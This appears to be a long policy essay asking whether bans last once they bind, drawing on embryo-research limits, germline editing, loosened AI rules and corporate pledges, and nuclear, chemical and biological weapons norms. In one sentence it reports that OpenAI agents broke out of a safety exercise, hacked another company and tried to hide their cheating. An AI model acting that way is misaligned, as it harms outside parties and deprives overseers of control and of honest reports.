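The legal limit is still 14 days in both countries. The Dutch government has promised to hold a public dialogue before it responds to the Health Council. In reply to questions from Dutch senators, Paternotte and Wendel (2026) wrote in *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag* that they could find no EU country with a longer limit.

The two Dutch MPs were answering questions about their own bill, which changes a different rule. Dutch law has banned creating embryos for research since 2002, officially as a temporary measure. Scientists could use only embryos left over from IVF, which are too old to show the first cell divisions. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted 38 to 35 to lift the ban (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). If two senators had switched sides, the bill would have failed. Once the bill has royal assent,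 it can take effect on 1 January or 1 July.

Like the whaling moratorium, this temporary ban lasted for decades. Ilse Bezaan, a senator from the far-right PVV, warned of "a sliding scale". The bill would let scientists edit the genes of embryos they create, but only in the laboratory. Other senators had asked about a possible next step, using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Paternotte and Wendel replied that this would need a completely new law.

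### Embryo models made from stem cells

Biologists can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to make structures that closely resemble embryos. In 2023, scientists in Israel grew some to the equivalent of 14 days, and British scientists then did the same. "They could have taken them further," Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute told BBC Science Focus, but they stopped because the ethics and the law were unclear. The 14-day limit had become a norm that scientists followed even where it might not apply.

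The Dutch Embryo Act defines an embryo as a cell or group of cells with the capacity to grow into a human being. Nobody knows whether any of these embryo models has that capacity. The direct way to find out would be to put one in a womb, which would be indefensible. The British Act was written with fertilised eggs in mind and doesn't clearly cover the models either. British scientists have had a voluntary code for this work since 2024.

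The Dutch government has proposed a new definition of an embryo in a separate bill, the Eerste Kamer's *Wijziging van de Embryowet naar aanleiding van de derde wetsevaluatie* (2026). The lower house passed the bill in June, and it was before the Senate in September. An egg fertilised in the ordinary way would always count as an embryo. A model would count if people could reasonably expect it to have the same essential functions for further growth as an ordinary embryo, should it develop through the stage when the body's basic layers form. The 14-day limit for a model would start when its cells organised themselves, and would be shortened by the model's estimated age at that point. A model that began by resembling a five-day-old embryo could grow for nine more days.

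The government deliberately didn't list the essential functions. The Ministerie van VWS explained in March that if an artificial placenta could one day replace the cells that form a natural one, a model without those cells could still count as an embryo. A list of required cell types would have excluded such a model. The ISSCR had already dropped its distinction between complete and incomplete models because a model might lack some cell types and still have a similar potential to develop.

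### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing, or germline editing, changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice in general.

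The American ban on germline editing trials is unusual because Congress has to keep renewing it. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a clause to the yearly funding law that makes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treat any application for such a trial as if it had never received it. If Congress left the clause out for a single year, the FDA could consider an application.

Scientists' own rules have been less stable. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use of germline editing until the safety questions had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus". The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions for AI. In February 2017 a committee of the American science academies, which had helped to organise the summit, concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under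 strict oversight, even without a broad consensus.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because the parents had safer ways to protect their children from infection. Chinese guidelines already forbade it but carried no criminal penalties, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

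The prohibition recovered after He Jiankui broke it. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. The organisers of another international summit in 2023 said heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on it.

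Companies started to challenge the prohibition that same year. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, and Preventive, founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, both want to prevent inherited diseases. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding, and its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Both companies launched with plans for laboratory research into whether editing could be safe. Such research is legal in much of the United States, but the FDA can't consider a trial while the funding clause stands. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in countries where editing embryos might be allowed, such as the United Arab Emirates.

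Britain has moved the limit on germline changes once. In 2015 Parliament allowed doctors to combine the parents' main DNA with an egg from a donor who has healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria have a little DNA of their own, and girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their children. The government accepted that this changed the germline but didn't call it genetic modification, because the DNA in the cell's nucleus stayed the same. Ten years later, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births.

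### Whether a limit survives once it binds

The ethicist Anna Smajdor, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint and suggests it may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". Scientists accepted the limit when it didn't restrict their research and began asking for a longer one once they could use the extra time. Smajdor adds that the public hears about the benefits of extending the limit from scientists, who stand to gain most directly.

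The British limit has existed for 36 years, but researchers have been able to reach it for only the last ten. As a crude estimate, if every possible yearly chance of failure seemed equally likely at the start, a rule that has survived n years has a 1 in n + 2 chance of failing in the next. The British limit's chance of failing next year is then 1 in 38 if all 36 years count as a test, but 1 in 12 if only the last ten do.

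However, the limit lasted those ten years, so people didn't abandon it as soon as it got in their way. Inertia may explain some of its survival. In 2023 the HFEA asked for wider changes to the 1990 Act, and an article on PoliticsHome complained that the government hadn't formally responded. But government inaction doesn't explain why the scientists growing embryo models stopped at 14 days.

People who support extending the limit can also argue that changing it openly keeps it legitimate. If Parliament votes for a 30-day limit after a public debate, scientists will still have a clear limit and a regulator to enforce it. People might lose all respect for a rule that blocked research into miscarriage for reasons they no longer believed in. The Nuffield Council consulted the public before making its recommendation, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people.

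Public support for the change is harder to show. The HFEA found evidence of support for an extension if the research was well regulated, but the campaign group Right To Life UK says that most people who answered the HFEA's consultation opposed loosening the rules. People who choose to answer a consultation often have strong views, so they may not represent the public. The evidence of support is also limited, because it comes from a small group of 110 people who learned about the subject from experts the organisers chose.

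Germline editing is better evidence that a prohibition can survive being broken. He Jiankui went to prison, other governments didn't relax their laws in response, and China strengthened its own. Still, few people have had much reason to break the ban. Editing can cause unintended changes, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an embryo without it. The ban will be harder to maintain if the new companies make editing safe, because concern about safety is one of the main reasons for the ban.

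### What this means for compute limits and definitions of general AI

The 14-day rule suggests that a compute limit is easiest to pass when no one can yet reach it. No model had exceeded Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP at the time. Companies might accept such a cap, then fight it a few years later when they wanted to train something larger. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would restrict developers immediately. That makes it much harder to adopt, but if it survived for ten years, that would be better evidence that it could last.

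A compute limit also needs to be tightened over time, whereas embryo researchers want their limit loosened. A 14-day-old embryo is at the same stage of development now as it was in 1990, so Parliament can keep the embryo limit equally strict by doing nothing. A compute limit left unchanged would become looser every year as algorithms improved. Governments could spend a decade discussing embryos without weakening the limit, but an AI regulator would have to tighten its limit repeatedly, against the wishes of the companies that knew most about AI.

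The Dutch bill on embryo models shows that legislators can extend a limit to a new technology. It would restrict how long scientists can grow the most complete models but expressly allow them to make those models for research, which probably made the bill easier for scientists to accept. Tightening a compute limit would stop developers from doing something they already do, and might offer them nothing in return.

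The bill is more useful as a model for defining general AI. A definition based on how developers train today's systems could miss a system made differently, just as laws written for fertilised eggs didn't clearly cover stem-cell models. A definition based on what a finished system can do has the same problem as the old Dutch one, because testing it fully could mean creating what the law is supposed to prevent. The new Dutch test is based on what people can reasonably expect to happen if development continues. An AI law could likewise be based on what a partly trained system would probably be able to do after more training. Officials would then have to defend that forecast against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

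## AI rules and pledges that have already been loosened

Governments and AI companies have already weakened several limits on AI, most of them within three years of adopting them. None was a ban on general AI, but they give some idea of how such a ban could gradually loosen. Regulators could redefine what the ban forbids, so that an illegal product becomes legal. They could grant exemptions, as governments did for whaling. Or they could leave a measure such as a compute threshold unchanged while technology makes it less meaningful, which would weaken the ban without anyone deciding to.

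### A definition that existing products might meet

In their summary of 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The summary doesn't specify which humans, or how many tasks make a broad range. Today's models do better than the average adult at many kinds of written work, but worse than a good specialist at some of them.

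OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman, at a briefing, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". OpenAI didn't officially call Astra AGI, according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

When someone asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, such a declaration would have had legal consequences, but by September 2026 Brockman could use the term loosely without them. Under a law with 20-year prison sentences, he would have a strong reason to argue that Astra was not AGI.

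Officials might want to agree with him. If the definition in the summary became law, they would have to take popular products off the market or interpret the definition in a way that kept those products legal, which would be much easier. The developer of a slightly better model could then ask for the same treatment. Officials who had decided that Astra didn't match people across a broad range of tasks would struggle to explain why a successor with slightly higher scores did.

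The wording seems to have changed before the bill reached Congress. The text that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call also describe systems that exceed human ability, and none of the three mentions systems that only match it. If these reports are right, the ban became narrower in twenty days. It is now less likely to outlaw existing products, but the permanent ban might no longer cover an AI that only matched people at everything.

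In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reported a more exact definition, which compares a model with a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and combines the results into a percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 less than 60%, partly because neither could form new long-term memories. If a law used a score like this, a company could keep a product legal by leaving out one ability and adding it later. Sanders and Casar's summary would cover such a product if somebody could "easily" modify it, but a court would have to decide what counts as easy.

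### Defining a ban by what it should prevent

The American bill also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This avoids comparing AI with people, but it defines the banned systems by the harm they could cause. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. A law has to work before the harm happens, so it can't rely on extinction as proof that a system was illegal.

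Sanders and Casar's wording is better than that, because it would ban a system that could disempower humanity, even if the system never tried. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the system had that ability. The company could reply that its model had never done anything of the kind, and only a catastrophe would be conclusive evidence against it. The British bill, which tests whether a system can neutralise the armed forces, has the same weakness.

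Courts regularly apply vague terms, such as intent in murder trials. But the lawyer argues that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, and that the threat of prison keeps people from testing the limits of the law. Companies that risk only a fine tend to go as close to the legal limit as they can, as multinationals do with tax law. The lawyer predicts that a ban on AGI would follow the EU AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems but lets them build them internally, and punishes violations mainly with fines. The American bill covers development and includes prison sentences, so this part of the objection doesn't apply to it.

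The essay recommends banning measurable steps towards the danger, as nuclear agreements do. Nuclear inspectors watch for 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missile controls apply to rockets that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The equivalents for AI might be an AI system's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without help. These abilities are harder to measure reliably than the weight of plutonium, because a test's result depends on who designs it and how hard they try to bring out the ability.

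Roll Call reports that the American bill lists warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans. Existing systems may already have this ability. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked another company, and Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating. A list of warning signs can therefore lead back to the same difficulty.

### Compute thresholds

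The lawyer's essay predicts that if nobody agrees on which abilities to forbid, policymakers will limit compute instead and companies will find ways around the limit. The Institute for Law & AI has published an article on this "governance misspecification problem", in which a rule relies on a proxy for what lawmakers care about and the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. Compute thresholds are one of the article's examples.

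President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25, and according to Stan, the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would begin at the same number. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model from October 2023 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below all these thresholds.

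Some thresholds are easier to update than others. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without reopening the whole Act. A US Senate bill on testing advanced AI, S. 2938, also uses 10^26 and would let the energy secretary propose a different definition, but only Congress could approve it, according to Congress Docket. The bill's text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations, which would give companies a strong reason to stay just under the threshold. They could also lobby Congress against lowering it.

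### American chip exports to China

The best example of boundary creep is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. They were legal to sell to China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

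In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for data exchange and relied on processing performance. A chip generally needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure that combines its speed with the length of the numbers it handles. This made it illegal to sell the A800 and H800 to China without a licence. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400.

In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the licence requirement to the H20, but in July it told NVIDIA that it would grant the licences. In December Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

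BIS wrote the new policy into its rules in January 2026. It had normally refused licences for chips like the H200, but would now consider each application if the chip scored below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed. Exports to China couldn't exceed half of a chip's American sales. The threshold of 4,800 is still in the rules, but it now matters much less. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and preserve the country's lead in AI, and officials argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, NVIDIA's main Chinese competitor.

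In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world and controlled the export of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

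Some legislators wanted stricter controls. A bipartisan Senate bill on exports of AI technology to "high-risk actors" went to the Banking Committee on 30 April 2026 (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

### The 2023 executive order and the EU AI Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House later called its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". The order hadn't forbidden anyone to train a model, so companies had little to gain from its repeal, yet it lasted less than fifteen months. Like the Iran nuclear deal, it was easy to end because Congress had never approved it.

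By September 2026 the government was reviewing some new models, including Astra, before release. But the review was voluntary and didn't amount to permission, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

The EU AI Act should be harder to weaken, because the European Parliament and the member governments must both agree to amendments. It came into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply two years later. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay, and a European Commission spokesperson replied that there would be "no pause".

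In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay anyway, saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

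Lawmakers postponed rules that companies hadn't yet had to follow. The delay didn't affect the bans on practices such as social scoring, which had applied since February 2025, or the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since that August. A rule may be easier to weaken just before it takes effect, when companies can already estimate its cost but nobody has seen its benefits.

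### Promises by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. That June the company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it deleted its list of applications it wouldn't pursue. The company now promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. OpenAI had made a smaller change in January 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on using its models to develop weapons.

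Anthropic's change is more relevant to a ban on general AI, because it concerned when to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment in a new version of the policy, which separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises to act alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In September Bernie Sanders's Senate office quoted the 2023 promise without mentioning that Anthropic had replaced it.

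Kaplan's reason is again the prisoner's dilemma. A company that stops alone may lose its lead without making the world any safer. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it doesn't apply to a law that stops every company at once.

Sanders's office also quoted OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of dangerous AI. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework applies that promise to models that reach a "Critical" level of danger, until the company has worked out what safeguards they need. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in cybersecurity, according to Horne, and OpenAI released it. The promise allowed development to continue with suitable safeguards, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI broke it. But OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are suitable. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk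 model without comparable protection.

### Limits that companies and governments kept

Anthropic kept some of its other limits even though it lost government business as a result. In the same week that Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, the US Defense Department demanded that it drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could keep these restrictions without falling behind in research, which may be why it kept them but not the promise to pause.

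Some governments have also added rules. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026.

### How long the loosened limits lasted

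| Limit | Adopted | Loosened | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide US chip export rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | January 2025 | Just under 15 months |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | August 2024 | May 2026 | 21 months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| US limits on AI chips for China | October 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
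| Google's promise on weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |

This list leaves out limits that nobody loosened, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI rules fail. It does suggest that boundary creep may not be the main danger to a new rule, since only the chip limits for China weakened mainly through exemptions and workarounds. Trump revoked the executive order, BIS abandoned the worldwide export rule, and Google and Anthropic openly replaced their pledges.

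None of these limits was a treaty or was protected by a taboo. Revoking the executive order didn't release China from any promise, and few voters would have been shocked by a change in the chip rules. The oldest limit lasted less than seven years, so these cases can't show how well a ban would hold after fifty. But even if bans grow stronger with age, a ban on general AI would first have to survive the early years, when these limits were loosened.

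Competition was a common reason for loosening these rules and pledges. Google and Anthropic cited it directly, and the Trump administration wanted to protect American innovation and the country's lead. A treaty that also bound China would weaken that argument, but only while American leaders believed China was complying.

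## Nuclear non-use and the biological weapons ban as lasting norms

Those limits on AI may have been too new for anyone to feel bound by them, but some weapons norms have had much longer to develop. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, only North Korea has openly tested one since 1998, and no government admits to having biological weapons. These cases are the best evidence that prohibitions can grow stronger over time, although researchers disagree about how much of the restraint comes from the norms.

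### How using nuclear weapons became almost unthinkable

In 1945 about 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Nina Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). Many officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. As late as 1956, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them.

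Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues that a taboo developed instead. She means a belief that using nuclear weapons first would be wrong, not just the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. President Truman helped start it by treating the bomb as different from other weapons. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He later gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency. In 1948 a UN commission put them in the same category as chemical and biological weapons. American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests then spread radioactive fallout around the world, which led to mass protests. By the mid-1950s, polls were starting to show that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first.

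President Eisenhower's administration tried to stop the taboo against using nuclear weapons from forming. In October 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the United States must "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". That month the government adopted a policy of treating them like any other munitions, and Dulles spent several years arguing in public that small nuclear weapons could be used conventionally. By May 1957 he had concluded that world opinion wasn't ready to accept this. The next year Eisenhower said that world opinion had more power than the new hydrogen bombs to make the United States follow certain policies.

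These discussions are good evidence because they were private and neither man believed in the taboo. The taboo constrained them anyway because they thought other people believed in it. Their successors were more likely to believe in it themselves. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations if they had used nuclear weapons. President Nixon talked to Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but Tannenwald thinks both knew that other people's beliefs ruled it out.

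The norm seems to have grown stronger with each crisis that ended without a nuclear attack, because the next leader would have found it harder to justify launching one. Tannenwald also attributes the taboo partly to luck, and thinks it might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

Eighty-one years without nuclear use isn't by itself strong evidence that the norm against it grew stronger. Even if the chance of use had stayed at 1% a year, there would have been a 44% chance of no use between 1945 and 2026. The change in what officials were willing to consider is better evidence that the yearly risk fell.

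### Deterrence as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for nuclear non-use is that leaders feared retaliation. This fits the United States and the Soviet Union after both had large arsenals, but it fits wars against countries that couldn't strike back less well. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald point out that the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons for about ten years but didn't use them in Korea or in several crises in Asia. It also ruled them out against Iraq in 1991, when a small nuclear weapon might have been effective in the desert.

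Non-use may also have had causes other than deterrence and moral restraint. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that the Americans had few bombs at first, doubted how useful they would be on the battlefield, and worried about their allies. The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders maintain because they fear setting a precedent. Such a tradition could collapse after one violation, because the precedent would already be set, while a taboo might survive because most people would still think the violator had done something terrible.

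Tannenwald thinks nuclear non-use is more than a tradition, because leaders have talked about it in moral terms. She concedes it is more fragile than the incest taboo, which survives frequent violations. Even a limited nuclear attack might persuade other governments that such attacks were sometimes legitimate. But if terrorists made the attack, governments might treat it as an aberration and strengthen the taboo.

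After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons against a country that had none, but it didn't use them. In November 2022 Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons or threats to use them, which suggests that breaking the norm would have harmed Russia diplomatically. But the United States had also warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, so fear of retaliation, rather than the norm, could explain Russia's restraint.

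Whether deterrence or a taboo explains nuclear non-use matters for an AI ban. Deterrence would stop working once a country could build general AI before its rivals had time to respond. A taboo might still restrain that country's leaders, but only if they cared about something besides winning.

### Survey experiments on the nuclear taboo

If Americans found nuclear attacks unthinkable, they should reject them even when they would be useful. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested this with a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the expected number of civilian deaths was the same. When both options had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 45%, about 51% did.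 Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cares mainly about whether they work.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tried to recreate the choice Truman faced in 1945. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 620 Americans for the study in July 2015, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

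About 60% of survey respondents approved of a nuclear bombing that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Almost as many approved when it would kill two million, Sagan said at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). When respondents were asked which option they would prefer, support for the bombing fell from 56% to 48% as the number of deaths rose. Some people therefore seem willing to approve of a nuclear attack they wouldn't have chosen, perhaps because they tend to support a president in wartime.

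Tannenwald argues that leaders also feared foreign opinion. In experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz (2024) tested whether people object more to nuclear use by another country than by their own. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory. Support was no lower when an ally or partner made the attack than when the respondent's own country did. Schwartz wrote in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents didn't have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

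In all these surveys, people react to a story in a few minutes. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such stories have no real political stakes or context. In a real crisis, allies, generals and opposition politicians would probably argue against a nuclear attack, but in Sagan and Valentino's story the Joint Chiefs give no opinion. Sagan said in *Nuclear Testing*, a Washington Monthly article, that he wouldn't apply the findings directly to North Korea, which could retaliate. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) criticizes this research more broadly for dividing motives into rational and moral ones and so overlooking important differences within each group.

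The surveys weaken the idea that the public would stop a president from using nuclear weapons, though they don't refute Tannenwald's account of what officials believed. They also suggest that support for an AI ban could be shallow. People might tell pollsters that nobody should ever build general AI, then change their minds if a president said it would save 20,000 American lives.

### Chemical weapons

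The taboo on chemical weapons recovered after armies broke it on a huge scale. Governments agreed in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but both sides used gas in the First World War. In the Second, they largely kept it off the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was one reason, but Price and Tannenwald note that the United States didn't use gas even against Japanese troops in island caves, where it would have been very effective and Japan couldn't have retaliated in kind. Armies had also made few preparations for gas warfare, partly because of the legal and moral opposition to it.

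Price told BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that the longer people went without using chemical weapons, the more they believed that nobody should. He also thinks that violators can unintentionally support the norm by denying their actions. After a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in Syria in 2013, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the outcry and the denials had strengthened the taboo. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up its declared stockpile. But neither the treaty nor the world's condemnation stopped its government from using chemical weapons again, including in a 2017 attack that killed more than 80 people.

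### The moratorium on nuclear tests

Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That September the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested six between 2006 and 2017.

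The treaty has never come into force because it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin revoked Russia's ratification, saying this put Russia in the same position as the United States. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. So the moratorium has lasted thirty years mostly as a norm, without the treaty that was supposed to make it binding.

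On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests wouldn't involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November Putin said Russia would respond if the United States or another signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty tested a nuclear weapon, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.

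The United States has since accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test in June 2020, and says Russia has carried out such tests too. Both countries deny the accusations, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Seismic data on the alleged Chinese test are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A site inspection could have helped settle the matter, but inspectors can't demand one until the test ban treaty is in force.

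According to the Arms Control Association, no country was openly violating the ban as of 9 October 2026, although Trump's threat still stood. Some American actions were at odds with that threat. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) set off chemical explosives in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the United States was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China.

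Self-interest helps explain why the moratorium has lasted. The United States has more test data than anyone else and can study its weapons with supercomputers. Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) thought that if the country resumed testing, others would follow and catch up. A pause on general AI could also protect an American lead at first. But that lead could disappear if rivals kept adding chips or found better methods, whereas nuclear test data from the 1980s are still useful.

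The argument over small nuclear tests shows a problem an AI ban could face. A violation just below the level that inspectors can reliably detect could weaken the ban even if it weren't dangerous itself, because a government that suspects another of cheating and can't check has an excuse to do the same.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. He thought such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections.

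The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret bioweapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that used civilian research as a cover. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise.

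In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some Western scientists believed the Soviet account. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the ban.

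The norm survived the Soviet programme. Yeltsin ordered the programme to end and didn't claim that Russia had a right to it, and dozens more countries have since joined the convention. No government now says it has biological weapons or wants them. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny. Russia has never let outside inspectors into its main military biological sites, so nobody can be confident that the Soviet programme ended completely.

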